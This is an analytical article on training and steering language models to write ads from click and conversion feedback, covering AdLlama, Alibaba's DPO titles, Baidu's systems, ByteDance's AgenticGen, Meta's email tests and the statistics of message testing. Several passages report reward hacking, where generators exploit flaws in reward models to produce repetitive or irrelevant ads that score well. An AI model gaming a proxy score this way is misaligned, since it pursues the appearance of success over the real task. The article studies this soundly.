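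AdLlama is a later version of the text generator in Meta's Ads Manager. An advertiser types an ad, the model generates variations, and the advertiser chooses up to five texts to run. The first version, from November 2023, used a small Llama 2 model that Meta had trained to imitate examples of good ad copy. A larger Llama model generated these examples from instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question", and Meta later added examples written by human contractors. This training can produce competent ads, but the examples don't show which of two competent ads gets more clicks.

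### Learning a score from pairs of ads

Meta already had that information, because advertisers had for years been able to enter several versions of the text for one ad, with the same image, title and audience settings. Jiang and colleagues paired these human-written versions and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as the winner. They kept only English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions, which left about 7 million pairs.

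They used the pairs to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores how well a new text is likely to do. The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn paired comparisons, such as the results of chess games, into a ranking. If texts A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, each text has a 50% chance of winning. If A's score is one point higher, A has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the sum of −log(probability given to the actual winner) over all pairs. A pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the model gave the winner a 73% chance, but 1.31 if it gave the winner only 27%, so confident mistakes add a lot to it.

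Only the difference between two scores matters, so a score is not a predicted CTR. The team also tried a reward model that predicted each ad's CTR directly, and it was worse at ranking similar texts. One likely reason is that an ad's CTR depends heavily on the product, the picture and the audience, which are the same for both texts in a pair.

On pairs it had not trained on, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 57% understates how well the model judges ad copy, because many of the recorded winners probably won by chance, and even a perfect judge would disagree with many of the results. If two texts have true CTRs of 3.1% and 3.3% and get 2,000 impressions each, the better one will have the higher measured CTR only about 64% of the time.

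### Training the generator against the score

The generator then writes variations of an ad, and the reward model scores each one. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the generator slightly more likely to write texts that score well. Nobody on Facebook sees the variations written at this stage. The method closely follows the one AI companies use to train chatbots on the preferences of human raters, but it uses Facebook users' clicks instead of raters' opinions. Jiang and colleagues call this method reinforcement learning with performance feedback.

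For an original text x and a new text y, training tries to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

The first term is the reward model's score. The second penalizes drift from the model that training started with, here the newer imitation model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It can be estimated from texts that the new model writes, by averaging the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to write each one than the starting model was. The third term penalizes each token (a word or piece of a word), because without it the generator tended to write ads that were too long. The constants β and α set the size of the two penalties.

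Here are invented scores for three versions of the blanket ad.

| Text | Reward | Drift penalty | Length penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only forty left", said briefly | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| The loom and the weaver, in a long paragraph | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "Only forty left", repeated six times | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The reward model scores the third text too high, perhaps because it was trained on ads written by people, who rarely repeat a sentence six times. The starting model was very unlikely to generate that text, so the drift penalty cancels most of the error.

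The penalties did not fully solve this problem. After a certain amount of training, AdLlama's scores kept rising while its ads became irrelevant or repetitive. Researchers call it reward hacking, or overoptimization, when a generator gets better at exploiting flaws in the reward model instead of at its task. The team used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgments to choose a version from before the decline. A platform therefore can't keep making its ads more effective just by training longer on the same results, and at some point it needs new ones.

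### The test on 35,000 advertisers

Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to AdLlama or the newer imitation model for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, and the advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher in the AdLlama group (about 3.3% versus 3.1%). If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). The paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but could be anything from trivial to large.

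Both groups had an AI writing tool, so the test measures how much training on clicks added to training only on imitation. It doesn't compare AI-written ads with human ones. The CTR figures also cover all the direct-response ads an advertiser created, including those that used none of the suggestions, so the effect on the texts AdLlama wrote could be larger than 6.7%.

But some of the gain may have come from advertisers running more variations of each ad, rather than from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created about as many ads as the others but ran 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions more. The extra variations also gave the delivery system more texts to choose from for each ad, which can raise CTR even if the average text is no better. An experiment that fixed the number of variations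 would have separated this effect from that of better writing.

Advertisers also chose which texts to run and could edit them first. If the blanket shop's owners find a suggestion too pushy, nobody sees it, even if it would have got many clicks. The training did not account for this step. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future reward model could also include how likely an advertiser is to select a text, which would train the generator to appeal to advertisers as well as their customers.

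This test is limited as evidence about persuasion mainly because the reward was clicks, and getting people to click is a much weaker form of influence than getting them to spend money. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they used click-through rate as a stand-in for conversions, which they found too rare and noisy to train on. They describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they report no sales figures. In the bank campaign that Schwartz and colleagues studied, ads that got more clicks were no more likely to win customers.

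The model also did not learn from the results of its own ads. It was trained on old ads written by people, and Jiang and colleagues describe the whole process as a single round of offline learning. They suggest feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training, which could let the model discover styles that no advertiser had tried. The test produced 640,000 ad variations that could be used to start this.

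AdLlama's generator learned from results pooled across many advertisers, so a shop with eight purchases can use a model trained on millions of comparisons. People who worry about these systems are right on this point. Jiang and colleagues think the method could also help rewrite public messages about vaccination or energy use, but they haven't tested this.

### Whether Meta showed the training ads at random

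Jiang and colleagues attribute the CTR difference within each pair to the text. That would be right if Facebook had shown the two texts to similar people, for instance by choosing between them at random. The paper's supplement doesn't say that Facebook did this, but it does say that the feature the pairs came from "automatically tests and optimizes" to find the most engaging version.

Descriptions of the feature from outside Meta suggest that delivery was not random. Jon Loomer, who writes guides to Meta advertising, explains that Meta shows people the combinations they are more likely to respond to, based partly on their past responses. MarTech's *Responsive ads come to Facebook with Multiple Text Optimization* reported that the system serves whichever combination it predicts will do best. The pairs may therefore suffer from divergent delivery, the problem that *Characterizing and Minimizing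 Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* examines. If Facebook showed the "only forty" ad mainly to people who click on ads often, the reward model would learn that scarcity gets clicks. The minimum of 2,000 impressions could add another bias, because texts that the system dropped early would never enter the data.

This doesn't undermine the 6.7% itself. Meta assigned the advertisers at random, so AdLlama very probably caused the extra clicks, but it's unclear how. The new texts may have appealed more to the same people, or the delivery system may have shown them to people who were more likely to click.

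Training data from random delivery was available years earlier. Mishra, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Create Better Ads*, used pairs of ads from Yahoo's ad platform, which picked at random among an advertiser's ads for each eligible user. They trained a model to "translate" the low-CTR text in each pair into the high-CTR text. In data from over 3,500 advertisers, retail ads consistently got more clicks when they contained phrases such as "free shipping" and "limited time offer". *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of rewarding a generator for clicks to a 2019 system that first learned to imitate human ads and was then trained with a CTR-based reward. AdLlama later used much the same method with a far larger language model.

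### Training directly on preferences

In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025), Chen, Ren and colleagues at the Chinese retailer Alibaba dealt with the randomization problem and dropped the reward model. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a generator to write product titles for ads on a large shopping platform. DPO scores a title by how much likelier the generator is to write it than the starting model was. It puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the generator on the pairs directly.

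Chen and colleagues' first model, trained on 50,000 pairs, beat the human-written title for only 42.1% of products. They blamed this on training data from products with too few views. Models trained on products with at most 100 views ranked new pairs correctly 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for models trained on products with more than 500 views. The latter figure is close to the 57% for Meta's reward model, though the two tasks differ.

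For the second attempt, they generated five titles for each of 200,000 products, each in the style of a different successful ad. They tested these against the human titles for two weeks on 5% of the platform's traffic. A second, equally large group of users saw the same titles. If a title beat the human one in the first group but not in the second, the win might have been luck, so that pair of titles counted half as much in training. Pairs with a bigger difference in click-through rate counted more.

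The team then tried the trained model on a million other products. Its titles had a CTR 4.76% higher than human-written ones, while titles from the same language model with only a simple prompt had a CTR 9.83% lower. Feedback from real users therefore made a large difference to what the model wrote. Since late 2024, with all the platform's traffic, the gain over human titles has been 1.11%, along with 1.02% more revenue per impression. Chen and colleagues describe the human titles as often stuffed with keywords and hard to read, so part of the gain may come from better prose.

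### Rewarding more than clicks

The Chinese search company Baidu uses a reward in which clicks play a smaller part. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator for the longer descriptions that appear under search ad titles. The generator writes a draft, receives criticism from two AI judges, and revises. One judge checks whether the description contains knowledge relevant to the search, and the other checks whether the advertiser's own web page supports its claims.

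The reward is a weighted sum of the judges' verdicts, each 0 or 1, and a predicted CTR. The weights are 1 for knowledge, 2 for agreement with the web page and 5 for CTR. Although CTR has the largest weight, it adds only about 0.6 to the reward because the predicted CTR is about 12%. A description that fails the web page check loses 2 points, and its predicted CTR would have to be 40 percentage points higher to make up for that. A small change to the weights could make the same system optimize much more strongly for clicks.

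Baidu updates its CTR prediction model every day with the previous day's clicks, so the reward follows changes in what people respond to. Wei and colleagues don't describe a similar routine for the generator. If Baidu trains the generator only occasionally, it stays mostly the same while the model that scores its ads changes daily.

In a live test covering over 140,000 advertisers and 60 million impressions, Interactor raised ad revenue by 0.74%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13% to 1.40%. Human evaluators gave its descriptions the top grade 7 percentage points more often than the previous system's. Interactor has written descriptions for most of Baidu's search ad traffic since late May 2026.

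The revenue gain is small, but each ad received only two Interactor descriptions, which competed with other material in a pool that could yield thousands of combinations. More enticing writing probably explains little of the gain. In offline tests, the predicted click-through rate was 12.4%, against 12.3% for the best earlier model, while the share of descriptions supported by the advertiser's page rose from 73% to 87%.

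### Looking for repeated training on conversions

The worry about self-improving ads would apply most to a system that used real purchases as its reward and repeatedly retrained its generator on the results of its own ads. Several systems from 2026 have some of these features.

RELATE, also from Baidu, uses the reward closest to real conversions. Its generator writes search ads and is rewarded for the predicted probability that an impression leads to a click and then a conversion, as well as for quality and variety. In live traffic, conversions per impression were 9.19% higher than with an older generator. A model trained only to imitate successful ads had already gained 5.25%, so the new training added about 3.7% to that model's rate. Wang and colleagues call the improvement statistically significant but give no margin of error.

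Baidu also tested a version rewarded only for correct formatting and predicted conversions. Its predicted conversion rate was 0.450%, up from 0.128% for a version rewarded for formatting alone, but its ads were much more repetitive, and less accurate and relevant. With all the rewards in place, the rate was 0.203%. These rates are the reward model's predictions, so Baidu may have given up more than half of the possible conversions to keep its ads varied and accurate, or the generator may have found phrases that the model overrates, as AdLlama did. A live test of the version with only two rewards could show which, though Baidu has good reasons not to run one.

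RELATE predicts conversions from past data, and its published results come from one course of training. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a video system at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, has more of the components needed to repeatedly generate ads, test them and retrain on the results. The system makes 12 video ads for each product and shows them at random in a reserved part of TikTok's traffic, bypassing the usual delivery system. The best and worst of the 12 form a training pair for a Bradley-Terry reward model. The generator trains first with DPO, then on its own outputs as scored by this reward model and a second one, trained on human judgments to penalize visual defects and clickbait.

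Random delivery removes the audience problem, but the results are still noisy because a video needs only 1,000 impressions to be included. If all 12 videos had the same true CTR of 3% and 1,000 impressions each, the luckiest would typically show about 3.9% and the unluckiest 2.1%. Many pairs could therefore be nearly meaningless, although chance errors should mostly cancel out over many products.

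In a live test, the trained generator's videos had a click-through rate 2.72% higher than those of the model it started from, and a conversion rate 2.63% higher. The feedback was mainly clicks, so the higher conversion rate is encouraging for advertisers. It suggests that clicks and purchases don't always diverge as they did at the bank. Both figures measure the gain from the first round of feedback, and the risk of compounding depends on whether a fifth or a tenth round would add as much.

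Other recent systems are further from this kind of loop. *CutAgent* (2026), which plans video ads for online shops, trains against a model that is fixed during training and sorts ads into low, middle and high CTR. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) leaves the generator unchanged and uses past tests to choose among its drafts.

No system published in 2026 appears to retrain its generator repeatedly on real conversions. One obstacle is that purchases are rare, and another may be who owns the data. Mishra and colleagues used only clicks because click data usually belongs to the platform, which may combine it across advertisers. Still, companies do not have to publish what they build, and publication can take a while. Meta finished testing AdLlama in April 2024 and described it publicly in July 2025, so a system that began running this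 autumn might not appear in a paper until 2028.

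## Using past tests to decide what to generate and test next

An advertiser can use past test results to retrain the generator, or leave it unchanged and use the results to revise its instructions and choose which of its drafts to test live. The second approach works with any off-the-shelf language model, and Meta has already used it in at least three large campaigns.

### From one human text to a slate of fifty

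*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, a July 2026 paper by Kevin Lee of the University of Michigan and seven researchers at Meta, describes the system. A language model writes the texts, and a much smaller ranking model, trained on past randomized tests, scores them. Open and click rates vary with the season and the audience, so the ranking model uses only the order in which texts ranked within each test. Like AdLlama's reward model, it turns these comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, but it scores each text as a change from a starting text. For the main campaign, Lee and his coauthors trained it on one advertiser's own tests.

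The procedure for a new campaign is:

1. Give the language model one human-written text and ask for five versions that would do better.
2. Have the ranking model put the five in order.
3. Show the language model the ordered list and ask for a critique: what the top texts have in common, and what to avoid.
4. Give it the critique, the original and the top-ranked version, and ask for five more texts.
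5. Have the ranking model reorder all ten.
6. Repeat this many times in parallel, and send the top text from each run to a human reviewer.
7. Test the approved texts on real people, using Thompson sampling to move traffic toward the better ones.

The critique carries information from past tests into new texts, so what the system writes depends on past results even though the generator never changes. If texts with exact numbers had won the blanket shop's past tests, the ranking model would put "only forty left" near the top, the critique would probably recommend exact numbers, and the next five texts would contain more of them. If stories about weavers had won instead, the next five texts would be different.

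### The email experiment

The main test compared 10 human-written and 40 AI-refined versions of a promotional email, sent to 5.1 million people in three batches. The best AI version had a 45.1% higher open rate than the best human one. Lee and colleagues report similar results from two other campaigns. In a push notification sent to 2.7 million people, the best of 10 AI versions beat the best of three human ones by 46.7%. In a second email, sent to 2.1 million people, the best of 25 AI versions beat the best of seven human ones by 36.2%.

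Chance probably explains little of the 45%. If the batches were equal in size, about 34,000 people received each version in the first batch, before the bandit began sending some versions to more people than others. The versions went to comparable groups, so the winner didn't do better because a delivery system had sent it to more receptive people. In that respect, this is better evidence about the effect of wording than most advertising data.

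However, opening an email is a very small step, and people decide whether to do it before they have read the message, so the result mostly reflects what is visible in the inbox. A teasing subject line can raise the open rate without selling anything. Lee and colleagues don't report conversions, which they describe as noisier for each version and slower to arrive.

The comparison also included 40 AI emails and only 10 human ones. If AI and human emails were equally good, an AI email would still come first 80% of the time, and AI emails would take all six top places, as they did here, 24% of the time. Eight of the top ten were AI-refined, which matches their 80% share of all the emails. These counts are about what chance would produce, although Lee and colleagues say that AI versions were concentrated at the top.

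The larger number of AI emails doesn't easily explain the size of the gap. Figures from the paper's simulations imply that the best human email beat the average human one by only about 2%, so thirty more human emails from such a narrow range would have added little. The AI emails varied much more, and many were poor. Only 22 of the 50 versions beat the human average, and at least two of those were human, so at least half of the AI emails did no better than an average human one. The system's advantage came from a few very good emails. The human emails were the advertiser's usual kind, and writers asked for 40 deliberately different emails might also have written a few very good ones.

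It is also unclear how much the ranking model contributed. The version it ranked first finished 43rd of 50, and it ranked the actual winner 19th. Only six versions beat the best human email, and five of them were in the model's top 30 but none in its top 10. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model can't pick a winner but can help choose a set of versions that includes some winners. But 30 versions picked at random from the 50 would include at least five of the six about 22% of the time.

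This may underrate the ranking model, because each AI email had already ranked first among the ten in its run, so most of the sorting was done before the test began. A third group of emails, written by the same language model without the ranking model, would have shown whether the ranking mattered, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Why one round of refinement was enough

An offline check gives better evidence for the ranking model. Lee and colleagues trained two ranking models on separate sets of past tests. They used one to guide the rewriting and the other only to score the results. The last column shows the second model's scores converted into a predicted chance of beating a first draft.

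| Rounds of refinement | Gain according to the guiding model | Gain according to the independent model | Predicted chance of beating a first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.355 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.221 | 56% |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.160 | 54% |

The first round of rewriting raised both models' scores. The second raised the guiding model's score slightly but lowered the independent model's, which suggests that the rewriting had begun to exploit the guiding model's mistakes. AdLlama showed the same over-optimization during training.

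*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares choosing the draft a model ranks first to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. A draft can rank first because it is good or because the model scored it too high, and having more drafts makes it more likely that at least one is badly overrated.

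That alone would make the winner disappointing, but not worse than the winner of a smaller batch. True quality falls only if the texts with the very highest scores are worse than those just below them. Khalaf and colleagues prove that for a broad class of methods, including picking the best of n drafts, true quality can only rise throughout, fall throughout, or change direction once as selection gets stronger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a rise followed by a fall as characteristic of best-of-n selection, and starts from the idea that the fall comes from drafts unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

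Suppose that in the blanket shop's past tests, texts with one exact number usually beat texts with none, so the ranking model gives extra points for numbers. The first round adds "only forty left", which helps. By the third round, the text reads "40 left, 100% wool, 2 sizes, 30% off, 24 hours". Nobody has tested a text like that, so the model has no data showing that the fifth number puts readers off.

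The last row of the table suggests a second problem. The third round also lowered the guiding model's own score, whereas exploiting that model's mistakes would have raised it. The language model may have run out of useful edits.

Both models' scores are still predictions, and if both make the same mistake, real readers might start responding worse to the texts earlier than the table suggests. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding that point, but it needs a sample of texts with both predicted and true scores. For ads, getting true scores means showing the texts to people. Lee and colleagues used a single round in their live campaigns.

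### Searching with as few tests as possible

Kang and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *TextBO*, treat ad writing as a search in which drafts are cheap and tests are expensive. The standard approach to such problems is Bayesian optimization. For each option z, it keeps an estimate μ(z) of how good the option is and a measure σ(z) of how uncertain that estimate is. A common rule is to test the option with the highest value of

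μ(z) + β × σ(z)

where β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Say the blanket shop expects a click-through rate of 1.0% from a new loom ad, give or take 0.1 points. It expects 0.9% from an ad saying the blanket is machine washable, give or take 0.3, because it has never tried one. With β = 1, the loom ad gets 1.1 and the washable ad 1.2, so the shop tests the washable ad.

Nobody can list μ and σ for every possible ad, so TextBO replaces the formula with a language model, called the critic. The critic compares the best and worst ads so far and writes a few general rules, such as showing people eating together. It then proposes five edits to the instructions for an ad image. An image generator draws the five resulting ads, and the critic compares them in pairs until one is left. After five rounds of edits, which produce 25 drafts, TextBO tests one ad. If it scores no better than the previous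 ad, the search goes back to the previous one. In the experiments, five searches ran in parallel, with ten tests each, and shared the same rules. Together they produced 1,250 drafts and ran only 50 tests, not counting those of the starting ads.

Kang and Yoganarasimhan prove that picking the edit that the critic scores highest out of N approximates the formula, with β growing in proportion to √(ln N). The critic's scores vary more where it is uncertain, so an unfamiliar ad often gets the highest of several scores. The proof assumes that N is very large, but N was five in the experiments. It also assumes that the randomness in the critic's scores reflects its uncertainty.

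Researchers tested TextBO on eight fictional products, including a plant-based burger and a meditation app. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated real Americans who had answered about 500 survey questions, and rated each ad from 1 to 5. Starting from the five worst of 64 ads, TextBO overtook the best of the 64 by the third round. After ten rounds it had gained 0.39 points, compared with 0.32 for GEPA, a rival method that in this setting makes one edit per test. Drafting 25 times as many ads per test therefore added 0.07 points.

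Gemini was also the critic, so TextBO may partly have learned to predict Gemini's ratings. In a second experiment, GPT-5 was the critic and Gemini rated the ads without survey answers. TextBO again overtook the best starting ad by the third round. This makes it less likely that the gains came from using the same model as critic and rater, but two different language models can easily favor the same kinds of ads.

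The simulated consumers resemble real ones only loosely. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, asked people from the same survey new questions and compared their answers with those of their simulated versions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, the average correlation was 0.20. On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect and random answers get 0.63, simulations given a person's full survey answers scored 0.748, and those given no personal information scored 0.734. Peng and colleagues calculate that the simulated average was about as far from the true human average as the average from a survey of ten people would be. Adding more simulated people wouldn't fix this, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction.

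Kang and Yoganarasimhan accept that the simulated preferences may differ from real ones. They argue that the ratings still allow a fair comparison between search methods, because the same judges rate every method's ads. This is a reasonable defense of TextBO as an algorithm, but it is not evidence that the ads would sell more burgers.

### Video ads made for one viewer

A more ambitious proposal, *NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026), would generate a new video ad for each person at the moment of viewing. It divides the work among four AI agents. One plans the ad, another produces it, a third checks it for quality and rule violations, and the last turns problems and viewer reactions into instructions for the next version. If someone swipes away early, the next ad gets to the point faster. A campaign can also tell a story over several ads. In one example, an espresso machine first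 appears as the answer to a rushed weekday morning, then as part of a cozy routine at home, then at a weekend brunch, and finally with a stronger push to buy.

This is a closed loop around a single person, which is closer than Meta's email system to what people worried about self-improving ads have in mind. So far it is mostly a design. The experiments tested only the planning and production agents, on 250 user-product pairs for each of two tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the videos. For stand-alone ads, the score for matching a user's preferred style rose from 1.8 to 7.1 out of 10. But the scoring model was given the same browsing history that the planner had used, so the score measures how closely an ad resembles what the person has watched before, not whether the person would buy anything.

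Personalization also had drawbacks. When the system inserted ads into a video the user was watching, the score for variety fell from 9.6 to 2.8, and the ads represented the product less faithfully. For example, an Adidas ad for someone interested in Nike could include shapes like the Nike swoosh.

Learning from one person is difficult. An early swipe may mean the ad's opening was dull or the viewer's bus had arrived. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback is noisy and depends on circumstances such as time and place. Someone who sees ten ads and buys nothing gives the system very little information, so it would have to rely heavily on data from similar people. To avoid costly live tests, Xu and colleagues suggest training simulated users or reward models to predict how people would react. They also warn that learning which strategies work on an individual could become undue influence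 over that person's decisions.

### Testing is the bottleneck

Whether such predictions can replace tests matters a lot, because ads now take longer to test than to write. A language model can write 1,000 blanket ads in minutes. Comparing them all on clicks would take 124 million impressions, and comparing them on purchases would take 3.6 billion, using the sample sizes worked out earlier for detecting a 6.7% improvement.

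So far, AI predictions are poor substitutes for real tests. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the winners of 330 real web-page tests from screenshots. The model scored 0.14 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. On tests with a statistically clear winner it scored 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero. A more expensive model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better, so waiting for stronger models may not help. Fifteen human experts largely agreed with one another but also did no better than chance.

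Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells AI evaluations of web pages, so this mostly negative result goes against the company's interests. Squoosh's product makes a prediction only when repeated AI votes mostly agree. Those predictions looked better at first, with a kappa of about 0.3. But on 33 unanimous predictions for new tests, the kappa was −0.10, though that sample is too small to be conclusive. The unanimous predictions were also almost perfectly repeatable, so asking the same model again is a poor way to check whether it is right.

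Predictions do somewhat better at estimating the average effect of a simple change. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) used real headline tests from Upworthy, a website known for viral stories. Headlines phrased as questions lowered the click-through rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, correctly predicted a drop but underestimated it at 0.045 points. Calibrating its predictions against real results raised the estimate to 0.079 at best.

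Advertisers can make modest use of such predictions by combining them with a real test. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) explains that this narrows the margin of error, and does so more when the predictions correlate better with people's actual responses. Under the standard formula, the share of participants it removes from the test is at most the square of the correlation. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20, so an advertiser would need at most 4% fewer people.

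Detecting large differences between ads takes far fewer people than detecting small ones. If one in 1,000 people normally buys, detecting a 45% improvement takes about 97,000 people per version, or a little under 5 million for 50 versions. That is close to the size of the main email experiment, so a very large advertiser could run the same kind of test on purchases, provided some versions improved sales by that much.

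The blanket shop could not do this, because it has no archive of randomized tests to train a ranking model on and far too few customers to test a slate of 50. Lee and colleagues caution that their method may not suit small advertisers or purchases made long after the ad is shown. The shop would have to use a ranking model trained on other advertisers' tests, which might have learned patterns that don't hold for blankets. Lee and colleagues used a model pooled across advertisers in their offline check, but they haven't compared it with one trained on a single advertiser's tests.

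## Estimating how much is gained by testing more messages

The gain from testing more ads depends on how much the ads' true effects vary. If all of the blanket shop's ads would sell equally well, the winner of a test is just the luckiest, and the shop would do as well by picking an ad at random. Some of the best public evidence on how much effects vary comes from politics, where researchers have data from randomized experiments on hundreds of real campaign ads.

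### How much political ads differ

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with 49 ads and 34,000 people, run in 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential campaign. Participants saw one or two current campaign ads, or a car insurance ad as a placebo, and then said how they would vote. Seeing a campaign ad moved vote intention by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

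Coppock and colleagues also estimated the spread, which is the standard deviation of the ads' true effects with chance variation removed. If effects follow a bell curve, about two thirds of ads fall within one spread of the average. The estimate was 2 points, almost three times the average effect, and with a spread that large, picking the best ads would gain a lot. But a typical week had only 1,000 participants, and chance alone could have produced the differences between ads (p = 0.07). They concluded that political ads have small effects in every setting they examined. Their data provide much better evidence for that conclusion about the average effect than for the size of the spread.

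*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) used far more data. Swayable, a company that tests ads for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns, gave the researchers every test of a candidate video from the 2018 and 2020 elections, so campaigns could not hide their failures. The archive contains 146 experiments on 617 ads, with about 500,000 participants. Each person watched an ad or a public service announcement about something like texting while driving, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

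The average ad moved vote choice by 2.27 points in 2018 (with a spread of 1.42 points across ads), by 1.18 points in the 2020 races below the presidency (spread 0.47), and by 0.85 points in the 2020 presidential race (spread 0.34). The 95% confidence interval for the 2020 presidential spread is 0.14 to 0.50 points, well below the 2 points from 2016. On average, the spread was about half the size of the mean effect, so an ad 50% better than average was not unusual.

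### The best of N

These two numbers, the average and the spread, are enough for a rough estimate of what more testing can gain. Write the true effect of each ad as μ + τz, where μ is the average, τ is the spread, and z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With perfect measurement, the campaign picks the ad with the highest z. The winner's expected effect is

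μ + τ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected value of the largest of N draws.

Real tests are noisy. If measurement error has a standard deviation of σ, the measured effects have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the best result should be m(N) times that amount above the average. But on average only a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead is real. The rest is luck and would disappear in a second test. Multiplying the two gives the winner's expected true effect:

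μ + τ × m(N) × τ/√(τ² + σ²)

The last factor is 1 if there is no noise, and about 0.71 if the noise is as large as the spread. A company with a long record of tests can estimate the spread and correct its results in this way. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide to using many experiments to improve the estimate from each.

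Suppose the average ad moves 2% of viewers and the spread is 1 point. The table shows the winning ad's expected true effect, in percentage points. In the last column, the campaign divides 100,000 test participants equally among the ads. Each participant gives a yes-or-no answer, which has a standard deviation of up to 50 points.

| Ads tested | m(N) | Perfect measurement | Noise equal to the spread | 100,000 participants in total |
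|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 2.2 |

Even with perfect measurement, each tenfold increase in the number of ads adds less than the one before. Picking the best of 10 ads adds 1.5 points, and increasing the number of ads a thousandfold, to 10,000, adds another 2.3.

With a fixed number of participants, testing too many ads makes the result worse. Here the expected effect is highest, at 3.5 points, with about 30 ads. With 10,000 ads, only ten people see each one, and the winner is barely better than an ad chosen at random. A bandit algorithm would do better than dividing participants equally among the ads, but it can't avoid the problem entirely.

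The formula also assumes that the ads are really different. The effects of a thousand paraphrases of "only forty left" will have a much smaller spread than those of a thousand separate ideas.

### The same calculation for real campaigns

This table repeats the calculation with Hewitt and colleagues' estimates. In each of the last four columns, the first figure is for perfect measurement, and the figure in parentheses is for noise equal to the spread.

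| Races | Average | Spread | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 4.5 (3.8) | 5.8 (4.8) | 6.9 (5.5) | 7.7 (6.1) |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.18 | 0.47 | 1.9 (1.7) | 2.4 (2.0) | 2.7 (2.3) | 3.0 (2.5) |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1.4 (1.2) | 1.7 (1.5) | 2.0 (1.6) | 2.2 (1.8) |

In the presidential race, even a campaign that knew exactly how well each of 10,000 ads worked would find that the best one moved only about 2 people in 100, measured immediately after they watched it. Such an ad is far from irresistible, but it would be two and a half times as effective as the average one. That would be very valuable to a campaign that has already paid for the airtime, and it could decide a close election.

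Even the figures in parentheses assume that a campaign can test more people than is realistic. For noise to be as small as the presidential spread of 0.34 points, each ad would need about 21,600 participants giving yes-or-no answers. If party and other background questions predicted three quarters of the variation in those answers, the number would fall to about 5,400. The presidential tests in the archive averaged 717 participants per ad. Testing 10,000 ads with 5,400 people each would take 54 million participants.

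### Choosing without testing

A campaign could avoid this cost if it knew in advance which ads would work best. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code the ads for features that academics or campaign professionals consider persuasive, such as anger, a positive tone, new facts, or an ordinary person as the speaker. The researchers then checked whether ads with each feature had larger effects.

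In 39 comparisons across elections, pushiness was the only feature with a consistent and statistically significant association with an ad's effects. Pushier ads did more to improve opinions of the candidate in both groups of 2020 races, but they had no such consistent advantage in changing votes. The coders often disagreed about which ads were pushy. The main features together explained between 0 and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects the upper figure from 32%. Features that predicted success in 2018 often failed to do so in 2020.

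Research outside elections has found much the same. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* covers many common choices, such as telling a story instead of stating an argument. For 93% of the main effects, the range of results to expect in a new case included both gains and losses in persuasiveness. So even if stories work better on average, they may be the wrong choice for the next campaign.

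This suggests that what an ad system learns doesn't simply accumulate. If it learns in one election that anger works, it may have to unlearn that in the next. Results for particular ads seem to last longer. Hewitt and colleagues reanalyzed tests of policy ads that other researchers had repeated after six months, and the ads that did better the first time also tended to do better the second time.

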